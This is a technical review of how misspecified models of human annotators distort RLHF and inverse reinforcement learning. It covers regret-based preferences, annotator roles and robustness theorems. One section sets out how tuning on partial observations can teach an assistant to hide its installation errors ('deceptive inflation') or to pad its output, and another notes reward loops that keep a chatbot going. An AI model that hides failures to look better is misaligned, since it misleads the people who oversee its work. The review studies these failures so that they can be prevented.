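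Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on regret don't have this problem. With unlimited judgments covering every pair of clips, any reward function that reproduces the choices has the same optimal policies as the true one. Only clips in which every decision is optimal have zero regret, so they rank highest. A fitted reward that reproduces the ranking puts the same clips at the top and therefore makes the same decisions optimal.

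The proof assumes that developers fit the regret model, which is harder to use than the ordinary one. Any change to the fitted reward can change the best decisions, so developers must either recalculate regret each time or approximate it. Knox and colleagues approximated it from a set of policies prepared in advance.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most developers assume that annotators compare collected reward. If people compare regret instead, what do those developers learn? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that both models have the same form:

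$$P(\text{clip 1}\succ\text{clip 2})=\sigma\Big(\sum_t g(s_t^1,a_t^1)-\sum_t g(s_t^2,a_t^2)\Big).$$

In the usual model, $g$ is the reward, while in the regret model it is the optimal advantage function, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is the negative of a single step's regret. The training procedure is the same either way, so if annotators judge by regret, developers who assume the usual model estimate $A^*$ and treat it as a reward.

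If the estimated advantage is exact, mistaking it for the reward doesn't change which policies are best. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. The highest possible total is therefore 0, and an agent can reach it only by taking a best action at every step. The advantage also makes learning easier, because a bad move is penalised at once rather than through its later consequences. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the estimated advantage than with the true reward.

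An inexact estimate can make an agent behave very badly. As before, adding a constant to every step doesn't change the predicted choices, so the data may not determine that constant. Suppose a van is three steps from its destination and next to a wall. Driving into the wall wastes one step, so its true advantage is −1, while a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0. If the fitted values are all 1.5 too high, hitting the wall scores 0.5 and a useful step scores 1.5.

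An agent trained to maximise its total score, with the fitted function treated as a reward, would drive the van into the wall for ever. Each hit earns 0.5, without limit, whereas driving to the destination earns 4.5 and ends the game. Treating the function as an advantage gives the right behaviour, because the agent then takes the highest-scoring action in each state and drives to the destination.

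The wall is one example of a loop, a sequence of steps that returns the agent to the state where it began. If any loop has a positive total, an agent that maximises its total score will avoid finishing. If every loop has a negative total, it will finish even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, with simulated annotators who compared regret. The two ways of using the fitted function performed differently in only 75 runs, and the explanation correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. In the other two runs, both ways led to almost optimal behaviour.

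The problem was therefore uncommon in these simulations, but it is hard to predict because nobody has worked out what makes the loops positive or negative. As a partial remedy, Knox and colleagues recommend padding clips that reach the end of the task with steps that earn zero reward. Comparisons with padded clips help to determine the constant. In the simulations, padding moved the highest fitted value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

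### Conversations with several turns

When an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt and the conversation ends there, the answer with the higher reward also has the lower regret, so the two annotator models predict the same preference. Their predictions can differ when the conversation continues.

Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. The chatbot can guess what the user meant, which earns a reward of 3 and ends the conversation, or it can ask for clarification, which earns no immediate reward but leads to an answer with a reward of 5. An annotator who compares immediate reward picks the guess with probability $\sigma(3)$, or 95%. An annotator who compares regret picks asking for clarification with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, because the guess has a regret of 2 and asking has none.

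Developers have commonly tuned chatbots to maximise the score of the next reply alone, even in long conversations. Knox and colleagues call this an unexplained choice if the score is a reward, since an agent should normally take later rewards into account. If annotators compare regret, however, the score already includes the expected effect on later turns. Choosing the best next reply is then correct, although developers have mistaken the score for a reward.

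That explanation would matter if developers added up the scores over a whole conversation or a long task. A score slightly too high at every turn would then reward the chatbot for keeping the conversation going, just as the van's score rewarded it for hitting the wall. This is an inference from the grid worlds, and Knox and colleagues didn't test it on language models. It also assumes that annotators can foresee where a reply will lead, which is much harder in a conversation than on a map.

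### Changing the annotators to fit the model

Developers can also leave the annotator model alone and try to make people behave as it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game:

- **Showing the number.** The screen displayed each clip's collected reward or its regret, but the instructions didn't tell people to use it.
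- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, then practised choosing by it and received feedback.
- **Changing the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the screen asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making".

Each experiment had a control group. In a follow-up to the training experiment, the researchers used the delivery game to teach people, then asked them to judge clips from a new spaceship game with different rewards. The table shows how often people chose the clip with the higher collected reward or the lower regret. The number before each arrow is for the control group, and the number after it is for the group the researchers tried to influence.

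| Intervention | Chose by collected reward | Chose by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing the number had a large effect, but it's impractical because developers would have to know the true reward already, and then they wouldn't need to learn it. Training is practical, and it increased the use of collected reward even in the new game, but not the use of regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired, since those trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on collected reward. The control group was also already close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

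Trained participants were asked which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score, instead of the neutral question about which path they preferred. Some of the improvement in the training results may therefore come from asking people for a calculation rather than a preference. Those experiments also had only ten people in each group. The statistical tests compared hundreds of individual judgments, so they provide little evidence about how much the effect would vary from one group of ten to another.

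Changing the question is easy, but its effects are hard to predict. Asking about immediate outcomes moved people towards judging by collected reward, while asking about decision-making had no clear effect. In another follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could have a bad outcome. They asked one group which path they would prefer to start with, hoping its members would judge the van's final position, including any luck along the way. Instead, the question made their choices fit regret significantly better.

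When people followed the annotator model more closely, the learned reward didn't always improve. People trained to choose by collected reward in the original game followed that rule much more closely than the control group, but the rewards fitted to their choices led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problem described earlier, that choices based on collected reward may not determine the best policy, even when people follow the annotator model.

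In the control groups, where nobody tried to influence people's choices, regret predicted those choices better than collected reward did in all four experiments in the table. These experiments are a useful repetition of the 2022 study but not an independent one, because much the same team ran them and all of them used small grid games.

On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained in the original game to judge by regret rated their agreement with that rule at 6.3, while those trained to judge by collected reward rated theirs at 4.2. Developers can train annotators to apply a rule they only half accept, but the developers would then have to be confident that the rule is better than the annotators' own judgment.

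### Judges who see only part of the work

The regret model assumes that annotators can see what happened and judge it well, but often they can't. For example, a coding assistant may run hundreds of commands and leave only a short log. The annotator then lacks information needed to judge the work, whereas hidden context is missing only from the reward model.

Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an annotator who sees an incomplete record, forms a belief about what might have happened, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. If developers assume that the annotator saw everything, tuning favours work that looks good on the record. Lang and colleagues define two failures that can result, each relative to some other policy that the developers could have trained:

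- **Deceptive inflation** means that the annotator overestimates the model's work by more on average, and the work also looks better.
- **Overjustification** means that the annotator underestimates the work by less on average, but the work is actually worse. The model has given up some real value to make a better impression.

They prove that if optimizing apparent value produces a policy that isn't the best, that policy shows at least one of these failures relative to the best one. On average, apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. A policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse has a larger gap between apparent and true value, so its overestimation must be higher, its underestimation lower, or both.

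The following small example shows both failures. An assistant installs software and succeeds 60% of the time. Success is worth 10 to the user. A failed installation is worth 0 if the user sees an error message, and −2 if the assistant hides it, because the user then doesn't know that anything went wrong. The assistant can also print a full log, which shows whether the installation succeeded but lowers the value to the user by 1 because it adds clutter and takes time to read.

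The annotator sees only the screen. A normal, successful installation and a failed one with its error hidden both print nothing. A trusting annotator thinks that a blank screen means success 90% of the time and values it at $0.9\times10-0.1\times2=8.8$. A suspicious annotator puts the chance of success at 25% and values the blank screen at 1.

| Behaviour | True average value | Trusting annotator | Suspicious annotator |
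|---|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 6.0 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Hide any errors | 5.2 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Print a full log | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Tuning teaches the assistant to hide its errors if the annotator is trusting, which is deceptive inflation, and to print a full log every time if the annotator is suspicious, which is overjustification. Installing normally is actually the best choice, but it never ranks first, whatever the annotator believes about a blank screen. Hiding errors looks better than showing them if the annotator values the blank screen at more than 0, and the full log looks better than either if the annotator values it at less than 0.

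A well-informed annotator doesn't solve the problem, because an assistant that has learned to hide errors has no incentive to stop. Suppose the assistant always hides its errors and the annotator knows this. The annotator then correctly thinks that 60% of blank screens are successes and values them at 5.2, their true average value. But if the assistant went back to installing normally, the annotator would value its work at only 3.1, because the annotator would still discount its successes and would now see its failures as well.

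Developers who know what the annotator saw and believed can sometimes correct for it. Lang and colleagues show that in some cases the judgments then determine the true values up to a constant, while in others the values remain ambiguous however many judgments developers collect. In the example, developers can learn from comparisons involving full logs and visible errors that a full log lowers the value by 1 and that a success is worth 10 more than a visible failure. If they also know that the suspicious annotator gives a blank screen a 25% chance of success, they can work out that a hidden failure is worth 2 less than a visible one. Without any full logs in the data, many combinations of values for successes and hidden failures would fit the judgments equally well.

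To make this correction, developers need to know the annotator's beliefs as well as what was on the screen. Checking the installation directly, where possible, is simpler and doesn't require modeling anyone's beliefs.

### Annotators without a settled view

An annotator can see everything and still have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often answer without a settled opinion. Part of their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave ratings from 0 to 100. People rated chatbots' answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms.

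The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. They then examined 44 inconsistent pairs in PRISM where the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were all identical, and sorted them by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from one person | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
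| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Fault in the task or its execution | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | An answer about people who lead insurrections got 63 and 85 | Use the rating |

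The researchers had selected cases in which people contradicted themselves, so the 25 cases don't mean that 57% of all ratings express no opinion. The researchers also sorted the cases using their own interpretation of each one. A person who rated a greeting 10 and then 100 might have had no opinion, or might have misunderstood the scale.

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator with no opinion resembles the random guesser in the section on errors, who shrinks the fitted reward gaps. An opinion formed on the spot causes a different problem, because it can depend on the wording of the question. Suppose 80% of people prefer a neutral answer when the question draws attention to balance, but only 30% prefer it when the question draws attention to directness. The fitted reward gap would be 1.39 in favour of the neutral answer with the first wording and 0.85 against it with the second, even though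 nobody's values had changed. Each dataset could still fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

PluriHarms shows that wording can change ratings substantially. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts equivalent in meaning, but 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a rating of 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request to do much the same thing.

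The inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points higher on average, so removing the inconsistent annotators raised average harm ratings instead of only reducing noise. It also changed the majority verdict for the 18.6% of prompts mentioned earlier.

The original labels were not necessarily wrong for all of those prompts. Some votes are close, so removing the same number of people at random would also flip a few. The scale may also partly explain the link between consistency and harm ratings, because someone who rates nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Filtering by consistency could then favour strict raters over thoughtful ones.

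Simple screening wouldn't identify the inconsistent annotators in advance, because their demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain it either, since the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and content of the prompts. They concede that richer noise models could account for some of this, but a single noise parameter treats someone with no opinion the same way as someone whose opinion depends on the question.

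These results concern ratings of single answers on a scale, and people may find it easier to choose the better of two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model. The evidence justifies asking some annotators the same question twice, but not removing every annotator whose answer changes.

### What the annotators are there to do

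Some inconsistency comes from unclear instructions. An annotator asked whether an answer is harmful could give a personal opinion, guess what most people would think, or apply what they take to be the company's policy. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers often haven't decided which of these they want. He distinguishes three roles for annotators, who can extend the designers' judgments to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority over how the system should behave.

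| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Someone has misjudged what the designers want |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Someone is probably mistaken |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community may be divided |
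| Authority | A random, representative group | The group needs a fair way to decide |

The annotators' role affects the size of the fitted reward as well as the choice of annotators. Suppose 60% of a community prefers answer A to answer B, and a representative group of annotators knows this. If they report their own preferences, A wins 60% of the judgments, and the reward gap is 0.41. If they report which answer most people would prefer, all of them pick A, and the best-fitting gap has no upper limit. The first gap reflects how divided people are, while the second reflects how sure the annotators are about the majority. A developer who trained on the second set of judgments as if they were personal preferences would conclude that the community was unanimous.

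Published projects have used annotators in all three roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Coyne classifies this as extension. In a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" and didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as a search for evidence. He assigns the role of authority to jury learning, also from 2022, which lets a developer choose which groups should decide a case and in what proportion.

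Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible because a group can't have independent authority if the designers remove members who disagree with them. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers' own aim is to follow the facts or the community's views. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. A jury, for example, can deserve deference both because it tends to find the truth and because its members were chosen at random.

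Coyne describes three problems that can arise when a project mixes roles carelessly. Developers can undermine their own goal, as when they want to learn a community's standards but reject annotators who don't share the developers' standards. Vague instructions can lead annotators to choose different roles, so that the dataset contains answers to several questions. And a company can misdescribe the process by claiming that the public or independent experts made decisions that the company largely controlled.

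The second problem is a particularly awkward form of annotator misspecification because the dataset doesn't record which question each person answered. Coyne suggests it may help explain why annotators often disagree. He doesn't test this, but giving similar groups the same pairs with more specific instructions would be an easy way to do so. He recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. For instance, designers might decide questions of company policy while experts judge factual accuracy.

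Deciding what role annotators have would also help with the inconsistent ones in PluriHarms. It makes sense to give less weight to people who contradict themselves if their task is to provide evidence about whether a prompt is dangerous, but if they are there to represent the public, removing them takes away their say. Removing them would also shift the decision in that dataset towards people who see more content as harmful.

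## When a modelling error stays harmless

No annotator model will match people exactly, so developers need to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. In the earlier examples, assuming the wrong reliability for everyone only rescaled the rewards, but ignoring a 10% lapse rate could rank a worse answer first when developers compared only some of the pairs.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove two theorems with opposite implications. Both concern demonstrations rather than pairwise judgments. A learner watches a person do a task, assumes a rule connecting the person's reward to their actions, and fits the reward that makes those actions most probable. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

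### Two theorems about demonstrations

The parameters $\theta$ define the reward. A person with reward parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta)$, but the learner assumes the probability is $\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$. The true parameters are $\theta^*$ and the fitted ones are $\tilde\theta$.

In their first theorem, Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, the fitted reward can be far from the true one even if the assumed behaviour is arbitrarily close to the true behaviour. Their proof takes any dataset and constructs a hypothetical person who behaves as the model predicts, except in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. If the reward is $\theta^*$, this person chooses actions in those intervals unusually often. Narrowing the intervals reduces the KL divergence between the person and the model, but the recorded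 actions still point to $\theta^*$, which can be far from the value the learner fits.

The theorem's lower bound on the squared error, half the largest squared distance between any two rewards, is too large in general. If $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and the learner fits 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25. The construction can still guarantee a squared error of about a quarter of the largest squared distance, so the main conclusion still holds.

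Such a person is very unlikely to exist, because their quirks have to coincide with the actions that happen to be in the dataset. Hong and colleagues require the recorded actions to be the person's most likely ones, but a tiny interval can have the highest probability density and still contain almost none of the total probability. This person would therefore hardly ever produce the dataset.

The second theorem gives a guarantee under an extra condition, strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as $\theta$ changes, by at least some amount $c>0$ in every direction. Then

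$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

The left side averages over datasets, and the right side averages over the situations the person encounters. With $c=0.1$ and a divergence of 0.001, the expected squared error is at most 0.02, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.14.

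The last step of the published proof treats an average over the person's actual behaviour as a KL divergence at the fitted reward, which is a different quantity. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. Let $D(\theta)$ be the average divergence between the person's actual behaviour and what the model predicts at $\theta$. The expected loss equals $D(\theta)$ plus a constant, and $\tilde\theta$ minimises it, so

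$$\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;D(\theta^*)-D(\tilde\theta)\;\le\;D(\theta^*).$$

This version needs only the assumed model to be strongly log-concave, which is convenient because the learner chooses that model and can check it.

### What the guarantee assumes

Log-concavity can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid where going up is best if $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. As $\theta$ rises, a sensible person becomes less likely to go up and then more likely again, so the log-probability of going up can't always curve downwards.

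Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether log-concavity usually holds. They also object to the assumption that exactly one reward fits the data best, which fails in most real problems. Their third objection is to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its parameters a lot without changing any decision, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same action are very close but can lead to opposite decisions.

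Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases, such as a wrong belief about how often moves fail to go as intended. The bound is proportional to the size of the bias, but the multiplier is 75,000 for a task with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98 (a reward one step later counts for 98% as much). We can therefore learn little from proportionality alone about whether a realistic bias does any harm.

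Their experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer stopping place worth 1, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The person either underestimated that risk or cared too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred value grew gradually with the divergence. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad, when the simulated player misjudged the engines or was still learning.

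Ten people then played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the assumed model changed from a near-perfect player to the imitation of these people.

In all these experiments, the unknown reward was a single number, so the data could not be informative about one part of the reward and uninformative about another. The human test also varied the model along only one path, from a near-perfect player to the policy that supplied the behaviour. A developer who improves a model without knowing the right answer may take a less direct route.

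### From demonstrations to pairwise judgments

Hong and colleagues didn't apply their theorem to pairwise judgments. The derivation that follows is the author's own. It assumes unlimited data and a reward that is linear in known features of the answer, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Let $d=\phi(x,y_A)-\phi(x,y_B)$ be the difference between two answers' features. The curvature of the expected Bradley-Terry loss is the matrix

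$$H(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sigma(\theta^\top d)\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top d)\big)\,d\,d^\top\Big].$$

Let $c$ be the smallest curvature in any direction, for values of $\theta$ on the line between the true weights and the fitted ones. The same argument as before gives

$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^*(A\succ B)\,\big\|\,\sigma(\theta^{*\top}d)\big)\Big].$$

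A single pair has curvature only along its own $d$, so if the reward has more than one weight, no single pair satisfies the log-concavity condition that Hong and colleagues impose on every observation. The average over many pairs can satisfy it, but only if the pairs differ in enough ways.

The factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is 0.25 when annotators split evenly, 0.045 at a reward gap of 3 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6. An error of a given size therefore does more damage when the choices are nearly certain. The table shows the effect when annotators pick the better answer one percentage point less often than the model predicts.

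| True reward gap | Expected choice | Actual choice | Error in fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.1% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 94.3% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 1.63 |

Lack of variety in the pairs can be worse. Suppose the reward depends on accuracy and clarity, each with a true weight of 1. In one dataset, half the pairs differ by 1 in accuracy alone and half by 1 in clarity alone. In the other, accuracy and clarity vary together. Half the pairs differ by 1 in both, and half differ by 1 in accuracy and 0.9 in clarity. In each dataset, the choice rate is a percentage point too low for one kind of pair and a percentage point too high for the other.

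| Dataset | Expected choices | Actual choices | Smallest curvature | Fitted weights (accuracy, clarity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities vary separately | 73.1%, 73.1% | 72.1%, 74.1% | 0.098 | 0.95, 1.05 |
| Qualities vary together | 88.1%, 87.0% | 87.1%, 88.0% | 0.00014 | 2.74, −0.83 |

The second reward model penalises clarity, although annotators like clarity as much as accuracy. It still reproduces the choices in its dataset exactly. The mistake appears only when answers differ in clarity alone, and tuning may well produce such answers.

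The inequality describes the worst case. If both choice rates in the second dataset were one percentage point too low, the fitted weights would be 0.97 and 0.94, which is harmless. But developers rarely know which way annotators depart from the model, so it's safer to collect pairs in which the important qualities vary separately. A language model's own samples may not include such pairs if its more detailed answers are also longer and more confident.

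The derivation applies exactly to a neural reward model only if developers train just the last layer. If they train the whole network, the loss is no longer convex in the parameters, and the guarantee does not hold.

### The kind of mistake matters

The divergence measures how far the assumed behaviour is from the truth, but some wrong assumptions are much worse than others. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases. Their learner sometimes assumed the correct bias and sometimes made the usual assumption that people are noisily rational, meaning they make random mistakes but are more likely to choose better actions. The Bradley-Terry model applies the same idea to two options.

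In one set of experiments, the learner started with 64 equally likely rewards and updated its beliefs after watching the person act. When it assumed the person was noisily rational, it often ended up with less belief in the true reward than if it had ignored the behaviour. A short-sighted person, for instance, may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The learner then concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

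A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another. This helps developers, who are more likely to know that annotators favour immediate results than to know exactly how strongly.

Bias sometimes made the reward easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a learner that knew how far ahead the driver planned ended with a loss of 0.69 when the driver planned three steps ahead and 1.38 when the driver planned seven, which is barely better than guessing among the four (1.39). The far-sighted driver behaved much the same whatever the reward was, so the learner could infer little from its behaviour. Chan and colleagues simulated all the people in these experiments, so it remains unclear how well the results carry over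 to real people.

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

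Freedman and colleagues simulated five versions of this mistake, with 24 cases of each. A person demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred what the person wanted. The table gives the average reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong options. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| Options the robot assumes | Best option available to the person? | Average loss |
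|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and some extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and some extra ones | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

In the last row, the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose the person knows only two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set of options omits the worse route and wrongly includes several better ones. The chosen route is then the longest in that set and has the most lava, so the robot infers that the person prefers longer routes with more lava.

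The average of 2.06 is imprecise because one case with a loss of 24.7 accounts for half of it. The median loss was zero for all five mistakes. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. The first two rows cancel for this reason, although individual cases can still go badly.

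In an ordinary pairwise judgment, developers usually know the rater's options because they are the two answers on the screen. The problem could return when developers infer preferences from how people use a product. If a user keeps the first answer without opening the two alternatives, developers who record it as the winner of a three-way comparison make the same mistake as the robot in the supermarket.

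### What inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which wrong assumptions are harmless under two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

The noisily rational model meets the weaker standard whenever the person takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. Suppose three actions have values of 2, 1 and 0, and a person takes them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The learner identifies the best action but ranks the worst action above the second-best. The model meets the stronger standard only if the person is noisily rational in the way it assumes, although the amount of noise may differ.

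Assuming that people always act optimally is much riskier. If a person takes the best action 99 times in 100 and the second-best once, a learner that treats every observed action as optimal will conclude that the two are equally good. Skalse and Abate prove that the optimality assumption is not robust to any misspecification, even under the weaker standard.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. A small error in the discount factor can add up over many steps. If a person is indifferent between 10 points now and some larger reward 100 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 implies the later reward is worth 27 points, while a factor of 0.98 implies it is worth 75.

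Exact agreement is a demanding standard, so in 2024 Skalse and Abate measured how far the inferred reward could be from the true one. Their scale runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies in the same order, to 1, for opposite rewards. They prove that if the discount factor or the model of the environment is wrong, however slightly, there is no guarantee that the error is below 0.5. They also prove that no continuous model of behaviour can guarantee an error below 1 if the person's behaviour may differ even slightly from what the model predicts.

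When a person is nearly indifferent between A and B, an error of half a percentage point in the model is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will pick A 50.25% of the time if they prefer A by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if they prefer B by 0.01.

This reversal often does little harm, since the wrong option is nearly as good as the right one. The measure still counts it as a complete failure because it ignores the overall size of the reward. But the stakes aren't always low when choices are nearly even. For the two coffee drinkers, a small error in a pooled choice rate could decide which of them gets a decent cup.

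These results allow every possible reward function, whereas Hong and colleagues looked for one unknown number in their experiments. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the failures, provided the true reward is still among them. The discount factor and the effects of later actions don't matter when a conversation ends after one answer, but they would in long conversations or when an assistant works through many steps.

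### A separate reward model or DPO

Training a separate reward model doesn't correct a wrong annotator model. If the reward model and the language model can both represent anything, RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy, so the same wrong assumption causes the same error in both. The resulting policies can differ when one of the models is too limited.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares the two methods under exact optimisation, before the errors that come from limited data.

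| Can represent the true reward? | Can represent the best policy? | Method that does at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both give the best policy |
| No | Yes | DPO |
| Yes | No | Separate reward model |
| No | No | Depends on the models |

In the second row, DPO avoids the faulty reward model. In the third, a correct reward model can still guide a limited language model towards better answers. The same work finds that DPO learns less efficiently when data is scarce.

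The third row covers the earlier example from Gopalan and colleagues, in which DPO made the best of three answers the least likely. IPO and another variant, DPOP, did the same in their simulation. A correct separate reward would have moved the language model's single parameter in the right direction regardless of which pairs were most common.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a broader claim for separate reward models. It argues that when the mismatch has size $\gamma$, DPO's error is at least proportional to $\gamma$, while RLHF's is at most proportional to $\gamma^2$. For $\gamma=0.08$, $\gamma^2$ is roughly 0.006. But the theorem assumes that at least one of the available reward functions is within a multiple of $\gamma^2$ of the truth, and fitting a reward model to people's choices may not find that function.

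Suppose a reward model can give any answer any score, and the true gap between two answers is 3. If annotators lapse and answer at random 1% of the time, the fitted gap is too small by 0.10. At 2%, it is too small by 0.18. The error nearly doubles when the lapse rate doubles, whereas an error proportional to $\gamma^2$ would quadruple. The reward model could represent the true gap, but it fits a smaller one because the annotator model is wrong.

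A separate reward model doesn't help with near-identical answers either, because the problem Mohri and Zhong identified affects both methods. They report that text from models trained with their margin had a 58.5% win rate in tests on two public preference datasets. This improvement is useful, but the margin doesn't give the model information about what annotators were judging.

### What the KL penalty can and can't do

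The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how much a wrong reward can change the model during tuning. If every fitted reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, swapping them changes any policy's penalised objective by at most $\varepsilon$. The tuned model therefore scores at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best possible on the true penalised objective, whatever the value of $\beta$. For example, if the errors are at most 0.25, the shortfall is at most 0.5, however much tuning changes the odds between answers.

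This guarantee holds only if every reward is nearly right, including the rewards of answers nobody compared. Even with the penalty, a modest overestimate can make a rare answer common. Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer a probability of one in a million, and all other answers have equal and correct rewards. With $\beta=0.1$, if the bad answer's reward is overestimated so that it is 1 above the others, its probability rises to about 2%. If it is 2 above, the probability rises to 99.8%.

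The KL penalty cannot reverse a wrong preference. Suppose B is better than A by 0.5, but the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.5. If the two start out equally likely, tuning gives A a probability of 62% at $\beta=1$, 73% at $\beta=0.5$ and 99% at $\beta=0.1$. A stronger penalty reduces the damage, but A stays above 50% at every finite $\beta$. A stronger penalty also limits improvements that the reward model gets right.

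Keeping the language model close to its starting model can even make a wrong ranking matter more. In an extreme example from Gölz and colleagues, this constraint kept the language model from producing the option that the reward correctly ranked first.

### Which errors matter most

The table sorts the main cases by the worst effect each can have. "Preserves the ranking" means the order is right and any change in scale is easy to correct. "Distorts sizes only" means the order is right but some gaps are too large or small relative to others, which can still mislead tuning when it trades gains on one prompt against losses on another. The entries for pairwise judgments assume plenty of data and, unless noted, a reward model that can give any answer any score.

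| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| All annotators are equally reliable, but developers assume the wrong level | Preserves the ranking |
| A demonstrator is noisily rational, but the learner assumes the wrong amount of noise | Preserves the ranking |
| Developers treat an exactly estimated advantage function as a reward | Preserves the best policies |
| The link is wrong but the same for every pair, and all pairs are equally common | Distorts sizes only |
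| Hidden context affects every option in the same random way, and all pairs are equally common | Distorts sizes only |
| The reward is linear, the pairs are varied, and the resulting errors are smaller than the true gaps | Distorts sizes only |
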